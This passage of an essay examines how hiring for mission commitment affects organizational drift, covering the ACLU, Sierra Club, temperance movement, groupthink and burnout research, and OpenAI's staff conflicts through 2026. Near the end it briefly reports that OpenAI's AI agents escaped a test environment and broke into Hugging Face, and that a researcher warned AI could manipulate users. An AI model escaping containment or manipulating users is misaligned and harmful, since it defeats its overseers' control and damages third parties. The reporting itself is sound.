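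Both sides can also appeal to the ACLU's founders. The legal historian Laura Weinrib argues in *The Taming of Free Speech* (2016) that the founders mainly wanted to protect workers' right to strike and agitate, and that the neutral defense of all speech came later. If she is right, an employee who values free speech because it serves justice is closer to the ACLU of 1920, and Glasser is closer to the ACLU of 1977. An interviewer who asked whether they believed in civil liberties would have hired both of them.

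### The Sierra Club's wider causes

John Muir and others founded the Sierra Club in 1892 to explore and protect the mountains of the American West. Its members have argued about the limits of that purpose for decades. Some thought that protecting the environment required a smaller population and therefore less immigration, and the club once took roughly that position. In 1996 its board chose to be neutral on immigration. Opponents forced a member vote in 1998, and about 60% of those who voted supported neutrality. In 2004 candidates who wanted the club to oppose high immigration ran for its board and lost badly.

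Money may also have influenced the board. David Gelbaum, who gave the club more than $100 million, told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2004 that he had warned its director in the mid-1990s that he would stop giving if the club came out against immigration. The members settled the dispute with a binding vote.

The later dispute was about causes beyond the environment. In 2020 the Sierra Club's director, Michael Brune, wrote that John Muir had made racist remarks. Brune also promised to change the club, which had long served mainly white people. Aaron Mair, the club's first Black president, and two other board members replied in *Earth Island Journal* that this account was unfair to Muir. Meanwhile the club put more effort into racial justice, labor rights and immigrants' rights.

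In November 2025 David Fahrenthold and Claire Brown reported in the *New York Times* that the club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, and had laid off staff three times since 2022. One volunteer recalled asking employees for help protecting wolves and being asked in return what wolves had to do with equity, justice and inclusion. If her memory is accurate, the staff's commitments could shape everyday decisions about which work got help.

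The club's leaders stood by the broader agenda. They argue that pollution and climate change do the most harm to poor and nonwhite communities, so an environmental group that ignores injustice will protect the wrong people and have fewer allies. This is a serious argument for a case like a refinery next to a poor neighborhood. It is weaker for causes with no particular link to the environment, and it does not explain why work to protect wolves should need a link to racial equity.

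Journalists covering disputes like these can obtain memos, work out when decisions were made, check budgets and interview people the organization doesn't want them to talk to, but they can't easily show that hiring caused the change. Reporters look for organizations in turmoil, so readers don't hear about groups that hired equally passionate people and had no trouble. Former employees and disappointed volunteers are also more willing to talk than people who are content.

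Money could also explain the changes at both organizations. Donations surged after Trump's election, often from people who wanted to resist him, and both groups suddenly had far more money than before. If Grimes and colleagues are right about the effects of spare money, the donations alone could have led the groups to broaden their agendas and hire the new staff. Separating the effects of donations from those of hiring would require knowing what recruits believed when they arrived, and whether each organization's work changed before or after they became numerous. Neither the critics nor the organizations have published that information.

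Even so, the ACLU letter is direct evidence that staff can care deeply about an employer's mission and still want the employer to do less of what it was best known for. Founders who want to avoid this would have to ask applicants harder questions than "Do you believe in free speech?" They would learn more by asking how applicants feel about defending the Charlottesville organizer, or what they would give up if two of the organization's aims conflicted.

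### The temperance union that did not change

A founder could respond by hiring only people who hold the original purpose in its strictest form. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which American women founded in 1874 to fight alcohol, ended up with such a membership. Under Frances Willard, its president from 1879 to 1898, it also campaigned for votes for women, better prisons and workers' rights. After Willard's death it concentrated on drink. It achieved its goal in 1920, when a constitutional ban on the sale of alcohol took effect, but the ban was repealed in 1933.

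In a 1955 article and his book *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield studied what the union did next. Drinking had become respectable among the middle-class Americans from whom the union had drawn its leaders. The union could have campaigned for moderation, but it continued to demand total abstinence. Gusfield found that its local leaders increasingly came from lower-status families, and that members' attitudes toward drinkers changed. Members in Willard's day had mostly felt sorry for poor drinkers and tried to reform them. Their successors were angry at prosperous people who drank and saw nothing wrong with it.

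The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) held to abstinence, and by that standard its members' commitment worked. But the same commitment made it hard to adapt, and it had far less influence than before 1920. Unlike the March of Dimes, the WCTU kept its faithful members but lost much of its public support. Some decline was probably unavoidable after the country had tried prohibition and rejected it, so Gusfield's case cannot show how much a softer policy on alcohol would have helped.

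Self-selection narrowed the WCTU's membership without any strict admissions test. After 1933, a woman who mainly wanted fewer families to suffer from drink could go elsewhere, including to the groups for relatives that grew up around Alcoholics Anonymous, which helped drinkers without asking the rest of the country to abstain. The women who still joined the WCTU were those whose cause was abstinence itself.

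## Groupthink and burnout among committed staff

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union kept its purpose and its most devoted members but could not adapt when public attitudes toward alcohol changed. A safety-focused organization may have a similar problem if its staff agree so readily that nobody notices a mistake. Committed staff may also work until they are exhausted, and then the people a founder was counting on to resist mission drift have no energy to do so or have already quit.

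### Janis's theory of groupthink

In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis used the idea of groupthink to explain why groups of able advisers sometimes make terrible decisions. He argued that members of a close group want so much to agree that they stop examining their plans critically. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the cases Janis used, including the failure to defend Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Kennedy administration's invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Janis compared these with decisions he admired, such as the American response to the Cuban missile crisis.

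The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, lists the symptoms of groupthink that Janis described. Members keep their doubts to themselves and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers few alternatives, ignores new evidence of risk and makes no backup plan.

Janis thought the most important cause of groupthink was cohesion, meaning how strongly members are attached to the group. In 1982, after studying the Watergate cover-up, he added shared ideology and stress from outside threats to his list of causes. A safety-focused organization that hires believers and then comes under public attack could easily have all three.

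### Tests of the theory

Esser found 11 laboratory studies of groupthink. To vary cohesion, researchers told strangers that their attitudes were compatible, compared groups of friends with groups of strangers, or offered a reward to the best group. Cohesion had little effect, and sometimes had the opposite effect from what Janis predicted. In an experiment by Leana, members of the less cohesive groups were more likely to hold back their doubts. *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen and colleagues, 1994) combined the results of nine experiments and found that cohesion had no overall effect on the quality of decisions.

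Cohesion based on members liking one another did more harm than cohesion based on commitment to the task or pride in the group. This is mildly encouraging for mission hiring, since caring about a purpose is more like commitment to a task than like friendship. The start-ups that hired for cultural fit were looking for something closer to friendship.

Leaders had a more consistent effect. When a leader announced a favorite solution early, groups discussed fewer alternatives and tended to adopt it. In Leana's experiment, members of these groups also agreed less with the decision in private, so some had gone along without believing in it. Kroon and colleagues found that accountability was a partial remedy, since groups whose members expected to answer for their decision made better and less risky choices, though they had more trouble agreeing.

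Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, came closest to producing groupthink in a laboratory. They gave some groups a shared label and told some that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups made poor decisions under this threat, but did better if they had an excuse for possible failure. Groups with neither cohesion nor a threat also decided badly, which Janis's theory doesn't explain. Perhaps the staff of an organization that thinks of itself as unusually responsible feel similarly threatened when someone accuses it of recklessness.

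None of the 11 studies varied whether members shared an ideology, the possible cause of groupthink most relevant to mission hiring. The evidence on it comes from historical cases. In 1989, McCauley reexamined eight decisions and concluded that the best predictors of groupthink were isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushed one option, and similarity among members. Eight decisions are too few to separate those causes, and knowing how a case like the Bay of Pigs ended can bias how researchers judge it. Grant claimed that hiring believers leads to groupthink in start-ups, and the researchers who studied Benedictine abbeys raised the same worry, but the claim is poorly tested, though plausible.

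### How dissent improves a decision

There is better evidence that disagreement helps. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was clearly the best, but the researchers divided the information so that few students could see this on their own.

| | Every member knew | Each member also knew | So each member saw | Full record |
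|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 1 good point, 3 bad | 2 more good points | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| Each other candidate | 4 good points | 2 bad points | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The extra points differed from member to member, so a group could discover that C was best only if its members pooled what they knew. Before any discussion, the researchers asked the students which candidate they preferred, and then formed the groups. In some groups, everyone preferred the same wrong candidate. In others, the members disagreed, and at most one preferred C.

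All 19 groups that had the full record chose C, the correct candidate. Among groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate, only 2 of 28 (7%) chose C. When members began by preferring different wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose C, and when one dissenter already preferred C, 26 of 42 (62%) did.

A dissenter can help a group without being right. Disagreement made the students talk longer, about 26 minutes instead of 15, and they mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. The members of one unanimous group compared preferences, saw that they agreed, and chose their candidate without mentioning any facts.

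One dissenter also did as much good as three people with three different opinions. A founder who accepts this result can still hire many people who agree, but needs a few who see things differently.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random, because they had to work with the preferences the students had formed. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 7% and 26% about 4% of the time. Even with dissent, three-quarters of the groups that had nobody in favor of C got the answer wrong. The students also risked nothing by disagreeing, whereas an employee who objects to a project has to work with the same people the next day.

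The students choosing a pilot all wanted to hire the best one. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera (2009) tested what happens when group members have conflicting goals. They gave groups of three French students a road accident to investigate, steered each student toward a different wrong suspect, and gave each one different clues. They told half the groups to find the culprit together, and told each member of the other groups to find the answer before the others did.

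In 14 of the 15 cooperating groups, every member named the right culprit, compared with 5 of the 15 competing groups. When Toma and Butera repeated the experiment, the figures were 12 of 14 and 3 of 14. The competing students held back the clues that only they had and were less willing to rule out a suspect. The second experiment suggests that this was because they distrusted one another.

The gap is smaller if a group counts as successful when at least one member found the culprit, which happened in at least half of the competing groups. Competing to be first also differs from caring about different purposes, but both can make colleagues distrust one another, as seems to have happened between BancoSol's social workers and bankers.

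### Learning the official view too quickly

Dissenters help only while they still disagree, and new staff usually come to share many of their employer's beliefs. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a computer simulation to work out what an organization loses when new staff adopt its beliefs quickly.

His simulated world consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Fifty people each have a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion, and these beliefs are random at the start. The organization also has an official view on each fact, which starts at 0.

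The staff and the official view then learn from each other. Wherever a person's belief differs from the official view, the person adopts the official view with probability *p*₁ in each period. The official view learns only from people who are right about more facts than it is, and March assumes that the organization can tell who they are. For each fact, let *k* be the number of these better-informed people who disagree with the official view, minus the number who agree with it. If *k* is above zero, the official view changes to theirs with probability

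1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*,

where *p*₂ is how readily the organization learns. If *p*₂ is 0.5, a margin of one person gives a 50% chance of change, and a margin of three gives 87.5%.

Eventually everyone believes the official view, whether or not it is correct, and learning stops. If staff adopt it quickly, they give up their correct beliefs before the organization has learned from them. The organization therefore ends up knowing more when staff are slow to accept its view, especially if it is quick to learn from them. It also does better with a mix of fast and slow learners than with staff who all learn at the average speed of that mix. Slow learners contribute most of the new knowledge, but fast learners benefit most from it, so nobody has a personal reason to be slow.

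March then let people leave at random and replaced them with newcomers with random beliefs. When staff learned the official view quickly, moderate turnover improved that view, even though the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. When staff learned slowly, turnover made it worse. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, also concludes that a little turnover helps and offsets some of the harm from learning too quickly.

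Turnover mattered most when the world was changing. In one version, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every period. An organization that never replaced anyone learned for a while, but once its staff all agreed, they could not notice the changes, and its official view ended up no better than chance. An organization that replaced about 10% of its staff each period stayed moderately accurate.

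March warned that turnover would be much less useful if recruits already held beliefs close to the official view. A public-health agency that hires only people who agree with its account of which hazards matter most could grow quickly and still learn nothing from its recruits. Years later, it might be inspecting for the previous decade's hazards, even though its staff were as committed as ever.

But the simulation is only about facts. The simulated organization has no purpose for people to accept or reject, so March's result isn't an argument against hiring people who share an organization's purpose.

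### Value alignment among effective altruists

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its organizations often look for "value-aligned" people, which is similar to hiring for mission commitment. Carla Zoe Cremer criticized this practice in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020), drawing on five years' experience of the movement.

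Cremer accepted that people who agree get more done because they don't have to debate the basics. But she could not find a clear definition of value alignment, and suspected it had come to mean sharing the movement's usual opinions, reading and habits. Leaders fund and hire people who think as they do. Members hesitate to criticize a respected leader for fear of seeming not to understand, and they discount outside criticism because they trust one another's judgment more. People who don't fit in leave or never join.

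According to Cremer, other members shared these worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. She thought the movement would gradually get worse at noticing its own mistakes.

Cremer's best figures are on ethics. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favored consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong, compared with about 23% of professional philosophers. She acknowledged that there was little other data and that much of her argument rested on personal impressions.

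Many people who replied agreed with parts of this, but some defended the movement. One compared the part of it that tries to prevent human extinction to an interest group for future people, arguing that the movement would need many more kinds of people if it were going to decide humanity's future, but that an interest group can reasonably put efficiency first. Others thought a young movement needs a strong common outlook and can broaden later, and that starting broad and then building a common outlook is harder. One person argued that people who aim to improve the world as much as possible naturally lean toward consequentialism, and that the movement was better at correcting itself than most.

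The interest-group defense works well for lobbies and research institutes, because other people can reject their conclusions. It works less well for an organization that makes dangerous decisions itself, such as a company deciding whether a product is safe to release. Schneider's cycle also makes it harder to broaden later than the advice suggests, because the people already inside choose who comes next.

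Another reply pointed out that "value-aligned" can broadly describe anyone who sincerely wants to find out how to do good, but that for some members it had come to require specific beliefs, such as that preventing human extinction matters most. *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, a later critique from within the movement, argues that the term usually means accepting a whole package of views.

### Agreement about goals and agreement about methods

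The broad and narrow meanings of "value-aligned" apply to mission hiring in general. Everyone at an agency that prevents drug deaths should want fewer people to die, but they need not all believe that supervised injection rooms save lives or that the agency's own program works. Toma and Butera's experiments suggest that groups do better when members share a goal. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' results and March's simulation suggest that groups do worse when members agree too soon about the facts. If so, agreement harms judgment mostly when it is about facts and methods.

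Shared blind spots could make safety reviews much less effective. Suppose a product has a dangerous flaw and each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of finding it. If they work independently and look for different things, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they all learned the same method and have the same blind spots, the second and third reviewers add nothing and the chance stays at 60%, even if they care just as much about safety.

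Goals and methods are harder to separate in a real organization. People who join an organization because they think it does good have a reason to keep believing it, even when the evidence suggests otherwise. A shared goal can therefore lead people to agree about facts. And some disputes that appear to be about methods are really about goals. When ACLU staff disagreed over defending white nationalists, for example, new evidence about the effects of free speech probably would not have resolved the dispute.

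Interviewers can still avoid the most obvious mistake, treating a candidate's doubts about the organization's strategy as a lack of commitment to its purpose. Asking candidates what they think the organization is getting wrong may help. Someone who cares about the purpose and knows the field should have an answer, and an employer that marks people down for giving one is probably selecting for loyalty to the organization.

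### The cost of a calling

Dissent takes effort, and committed people may have less left for it because they spend it elsewhere. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Many saw their work as a calling. Those keepers identified more strongly with their occupation and found more meaning in it than other keepers, but they were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to sacrifice pay, personal time and comfort for it. BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* adds that the job is physically demanding and can be dangerous.

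Zookeepers who saw their work as a calling also held their zoo to a higher standard. Founders who hire for mission want this, because people who expect more of their employer have more reason to object when it falls short. But the same keepers would put up with low pay and long hours, so a manager could exploit their dedication for years before they objected.

A survey at one point in time can't show that the calling caused the sacrifices. People who have already given up a good salary may come to see their work as a duty because that makes sense of the choice. Keepers who had tired of the sacrifices may also have quit before the survey.

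A manager at an organization with an urgent mission may ask too much of committed staff because the manager, like them, sincerely believes the work can't wait.

### Does motivation protect people from burnout?

Burnout is physical and mental exhaustion that results from prolonged pressure at work. *How Does Accountability Exacerbate Job Burnout in the Public Sector* (2025), a study of Chinese public employees, reviews conflicting findings on how strong public service motivation affects burnout. Some researchers found that this motivation protects people, others that it makes them more vulnerable, and others that it does both.

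Large reviews of related outcomes are more favorable. *The Antecedents and Outcomes of Public Service Motivation* (Tang, An and colleagues, 2024) combined 177 studies and found that employees with higher public service motivation were more satisfied, more committed to their organization and better at their jobs. It did not analyze burnout. *Can public service motivation increase work engagement*, a 2023 review of 28 studies, found a moderate link between this motivation and engagement, roughly the opposite of burnout. According to the review, the studies can't show which causes which.

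Surveys of current staff could also make motivation look more protective than it is, because they leave out everyone who has quit. Suppose an organization has 100 committed employees and 100 others, and 30 of the committed employees burn out but only 20 of the others do. Of those who burn out, 20 committed employees and five others quit. The organization now has 80 committed employees, of whom 10 (12.5%) are burned out, and 95 others, of whom 15 (16%) are. In a survey, commitment would appear to protect people from burnout, even though it had made burnout more likely.

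Burnout may also make people care less about the purpose. *The impact of job burnout on public service motivation* (2026) investigates this among officials posted to Chinese villages. Some of them have to spend much of their time answering inspections from higher levels of government instead of working on rural development. If work like this wears down their motivation, a survey will find people who are both burned out and unmotivated, but it won't show which came first.

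People also stay for reasons other than belief in the work. *Public Service Motivation and Determining Factors to Attract and Retain Health Professionals* (Fernandes, Santinha and Forte, 2022) reviewed 89 documents on why health professionals choose the public sector and remain in it, and found that pay was one of the common reasons. An employer that relies on dedication to make up for poor pay may therefore lose dedicated people.

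### Who burns out and leaves

Burnout can cause mission drift through departures only if burned-out people quit and committed people are more likely than others to burn out, or to quit once they do. Burned-out people tend to quit more often, but it is much less certain that commitment makes burnout or quitting more likely. Findings on burnout conflict, and Tang and colleagues note that researchers also disagree about whether motivated employees are less likely to plan on leaving.

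The zookeepers with a calling gave up more for their work and also expected more of their zoo. If the people who expect the most also burn out first, an organization loses the critics it most needs. This is a guess, because a survey of people still in the job can't test it.

Even a modest difference between the rates at which committed and other staff leave would change an organization. In the example above, the committed share of the staff falls from 50% to 46% in one year. If 20% of the committed staff and 5% of the others left every year, with no hiring, the committed share would fall to 30% after five years. In March's simulation, turnover helped because newcomers brought different beliefs, but burnout that mostly drives out people who hold the organization to a high standard would reduce disagreement.

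These departures are also quieter than the ones Hirschman worried about. Several people who left AI companies over safety explained their reasons publicly, which put some pressure on the companies. Burned-out employees usually leave without a public explanation, and both they and their employers may think of it as a personal problem. Leaders who have given safety staff an impossible workload can then replace them without having to defend that workload.

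Burned-out staff who stay can also contribute to drift. A tired inspector may check fewer items, and a tired reviewer may decide an argument with the product team isn't worth having this time. An organization can drift through small, uncoordinated decisions like these without anyone choosing to. These decisions would not show up in turnover figures or in an interview about values, since the inspector and the reviewer may believe in the mission as much as ever.

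An employer could find out whether it has this problem by asking recruits about their commitment when they arrive, asking everyone about workload and burnout each year, and comparing those who leave with those who stay. The answers would have to be confidential, because people who see exhaustion as a sign of weak commitment won't admit it to a manager. Exit interviews alone wouldn't be enough, because an exhausted employee will probably give whatever reason ends the conversation soonest.

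## OpenAI and Google: what staff did when commitments changed

Many of the people who left OpenAI over safety explained why in public, unlike most burned-out employees. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recruited on a public mission from its founding and Google mostly did not, so comparing them is a rough test of whether mission hiring changes what staff do when their leaders change course. The companies also differed in size and profitability. Google had about 85,000 employees and a very profitable business when its staff protested in 2018, while OpenAI had about 770 employees and was losing money when its staff revolted in 2023.

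### What OpenAI told its recruits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They said its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and that they would encourage researchers to publish. OpenAI paid well for a nonprofit but less than its rivals. Ilya Sutskever, its first research director, earned more than $1.9 million in 2016 and told the *New York Times* that he had turned down offers of several times as much. As in Besley and Ghatak's model, its jobs appealed most to people who cared about the project.

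OpenAI's founders knew that openness attracted recruits. In a 2016 email to Musk, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that as the technology advanced "it's totally OK to not share the science," but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes." So at least one founder expected to give up a practice that attracted recruits, some of whom may have thought openness was the mission.

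In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter. Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and help it. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that OpenAI had included the Charter in the criteria for its pay levels. Employees at one level had to "understand and internalize" it, and those at a higher level had to hold others accountable for upholding it.

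The leaders nevertheless changed course early. In 2019, when OpenAI had only about 100 employees, it created a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit, with investors' returns capped at 100 times their money. It then took $1 billion from Microsoft. Several senior people later left and founded Anthropic. The change in structure came before the change in staff, which fits Michels's account better than Schneider's.

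### The letter of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, then chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board's duty was to the mission rather than to investors, and no shareholder could overrule it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT's release and had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Two directors who joined after the dismissal replied that they had found him "highly forthcoming."

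Three days after the dismissal, employees began signing a letter to the board, threatening to move to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft had just offered both men jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and only one of the directors who had voted him out kept a seat.

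The staff had overturned a decision by the body that was supposed to protect the mission. Whether they were abandoning the mission or defending it depends on why they signed, and there are four plausible reasons.

Money is the most obvious possible motive for signing the letter. OpenAI had been about to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Microsoft promised to match the pay of anyone who moved, but what would happen to their OpenAI shares was much less clear. Nobody has published figures showing whether people with larger stakes were quicker to sign.

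Loyalty to Altman also fits, since the signers demanded his return by name. But Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that staff had been led to believe the company would collapse without him, and that some feared he would retaliate against them. Some employees may therefore have signed out of fear rather than loyalty.

The staff also had good reason to distrust the board, because it explained very little. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive the directors appointed, said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Employees who cared about safety therefore had no safety dispute on which to side with the board.

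Finally, some people may have signed out of concern for the mission. The signers accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees," and complained that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." The Charter supported the directors on that point, because in it OpenAI promised to help a rival finish first and so accepted that it was not indispensable. The complaint sounds more like commitment to the organization than to its purpose. Still, a sincere believer in the mission could have thought that a collapse would scatter OpenAI's safety work and leave its technology with Microsoft, which had no board like OpenAI's.

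Some of the staff who sided with Altman cared about safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, publicly called on the board to resign. Six months later he left OpenAI because, he said, safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

Nearly everyone signed, so researchers can't learn much by comparing signers with the few who didn't. Employees with different motives also shared a reason to sign, which was that their colleagues might leave. Suppose an engineer who agrees with the board values a working OpenAI at 10, a job at Microsoft at 6 and an OpenAI that everyone else has left at 1. If *p* is the chance that her colleagues leave, staying is worth 10(1 − *p*) + *p* to her, so she should be ready to leave once *p* exceeds about 44%. About 500 people had signed by Monday morning, which gave even employees who thought the board was right a reason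 to sign.

Michels thought that leaders were in danger mainly when they were divided, as OpenAI's were in 2023. Altman and the board each needed the staff's support, and Altman won it. A founder who gives a board the power to dismiss the chief executive should therefore expect the staff to help decide whether the board can use that power. Mission hiring may help if the directors have a mission-related reason and explain it to the staff, but OpenAI's directors did not give such a reason.

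### The safety departures of 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Leike and Sutskever, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. According to Lazzaro, the team never got the promised resources. Leike went to Anthropic to do much the same work, as one would expect of someone committed to the purpose rather than to the company.

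Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August. Nearly half had left in less than a year by this count, but it is a critic's estimate, and some of those people may have left for ordinary reasons. He said the departures were uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up."

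Leaving could also be expensive. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept them, and OpenAI dropped the terms after *Vox* reported on them in May 2024. His refusal is much better evidence of mission commitment than any answer in an interview. The agreements probably kept other people quiet, so the public record may understate how many left in protest.

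In October 2026 *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A Chinese commentary on the interviews by 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, argues that these people already knew about the risks when they joined but later lost trust in the leaders. Kokotajlo recalled OpenAI's leaders listening carefully, agreeing, and then doing nothing. Hirschman feared something similar would happen to officials who stayed on during the Vietnam War.

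Kokotajlo also described a "moral debt." In his account, the companies justify taking risks now by the good they will do once they have enough power, but they never repay the debt as long as rivals keep advancing. If he is right, commitment to the mission can help a company drift from it, because staff who believe in the eventual good will accept each step toward it.

The eight people who agreed to be interviewed are not a representative sample of everyone who left, let alone of those who stayed. They also left for different reasons. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was more concerned about AI's effects on jobs than about human extinction. Miles Brundage, formerly its head of policy research, left to found an organization that audits AI companies because he thought companies should not assess their own work.

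### The fight over the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The following April, 12 former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to persuade people to join. One of them, Todor Markov, who had since moved to Anthropic, called the Charter "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic people.

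In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all, following talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed the conversion in October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new company and could appoint its directors, but the cap on investors' returns was gone.

The former employees may deserve some credit for preserving the nonprofit's control. Only insiders could make their argument about recruitment from experience. But Musk, charities and prominent academics also objected, and the attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the conversion. As with the arthritis chapters that stopped a merger, the decisive opposition came from those with legal power over the outcome.

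Current employees organized nothing on the scale of the 2023 letter. Some may have agreed with the leaders that OpenAI could not pursue its mission without far more capital. Others had a lot of money at stake. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Pay at that level no longer screens applicants for belief in the mission, as it did in 2015 when Sutskever accepted less than he could have earned elsewhere.

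Judged by its conduct, OpenAI has drifted from part of its founding purpose. It began as a laboratory that would not need to make money for anyone, and it now has shareholders who expect a return. It is harder to judge whether it has also drifted from trying to make AI benefit everyone, because its leaders can say that the money serves that aim.

### Safety teams and safety staff in 2026

In February 2026 *Platformer* reported that OpenAI had disbanded a "mission alignment" team it created in 2024 to promote its founding goal, according to tfa.ph's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door*. The same week the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in a *New York Times* essay (ABC15, *AI safety shake-up*). CNN (2026) quoted a departing OpenAI researcher's warning that the technology could manipulate users in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand.

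In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The newspaper dated the change to the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). A spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety.

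Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for particular risks. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The dispute is mostly about what to call the new arrangement, and a better test of drift would be whether the assessments have become less thorough or easier to overrule. Risks that fall between two specialties could be missed if nobody is now responsible for noticing them. But a biologist who works beside the people training a model may catch more than a separate team would.

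On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, "breaking the trust essential to our work" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls over ‘abrupt’ firing of OpenAI safety team members*). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had invited to examine it.

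The three gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak said elsewhere that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been talking with other companies about limits on AI designs that are hard to monitor, and said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

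OpenAI told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that each of the three researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with the outside evaluator, but it did not publish its evidence. An internal memo it shared with NPR read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators inside the company. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

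Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI had good reason to enforce, or whether OpenAI enforced it selectively against people it found inconvenient. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it, so each side could sincerely believe its own account of the rules.

The effect on remaining staff depends more on what they believe happened than on what did. If talking to METR seems dangerous, staff will tell its evaluators less, which would weaken the kind of outside inspection that seemed to matter in the Benedictine communities. The three ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people," the slogan that hundreds of employees posted in support of Altman in 2023. It carried much more force then, when nearly the whole company was threatening to leave.

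In the same week, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned. In three and a half years at the company, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, at a company that "sprints from one launch to the next." He wanted AI companies to add layers of backup, as nuclear plants do, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

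Robinson's criticism is a problem for mission hiring because he did not blame the people. If he is right, OpenAI could replace every employee with a more committed one and still take too little care, since the launch schedule would be the same. OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its testing systems and working more with outside testers. It also shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model that week because it had failed the company's own safety tests. That decision is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always overrides safety, and it suggests that binding safety tests can stop a launch without anyone having to resign.

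### Google's pledge on weapons

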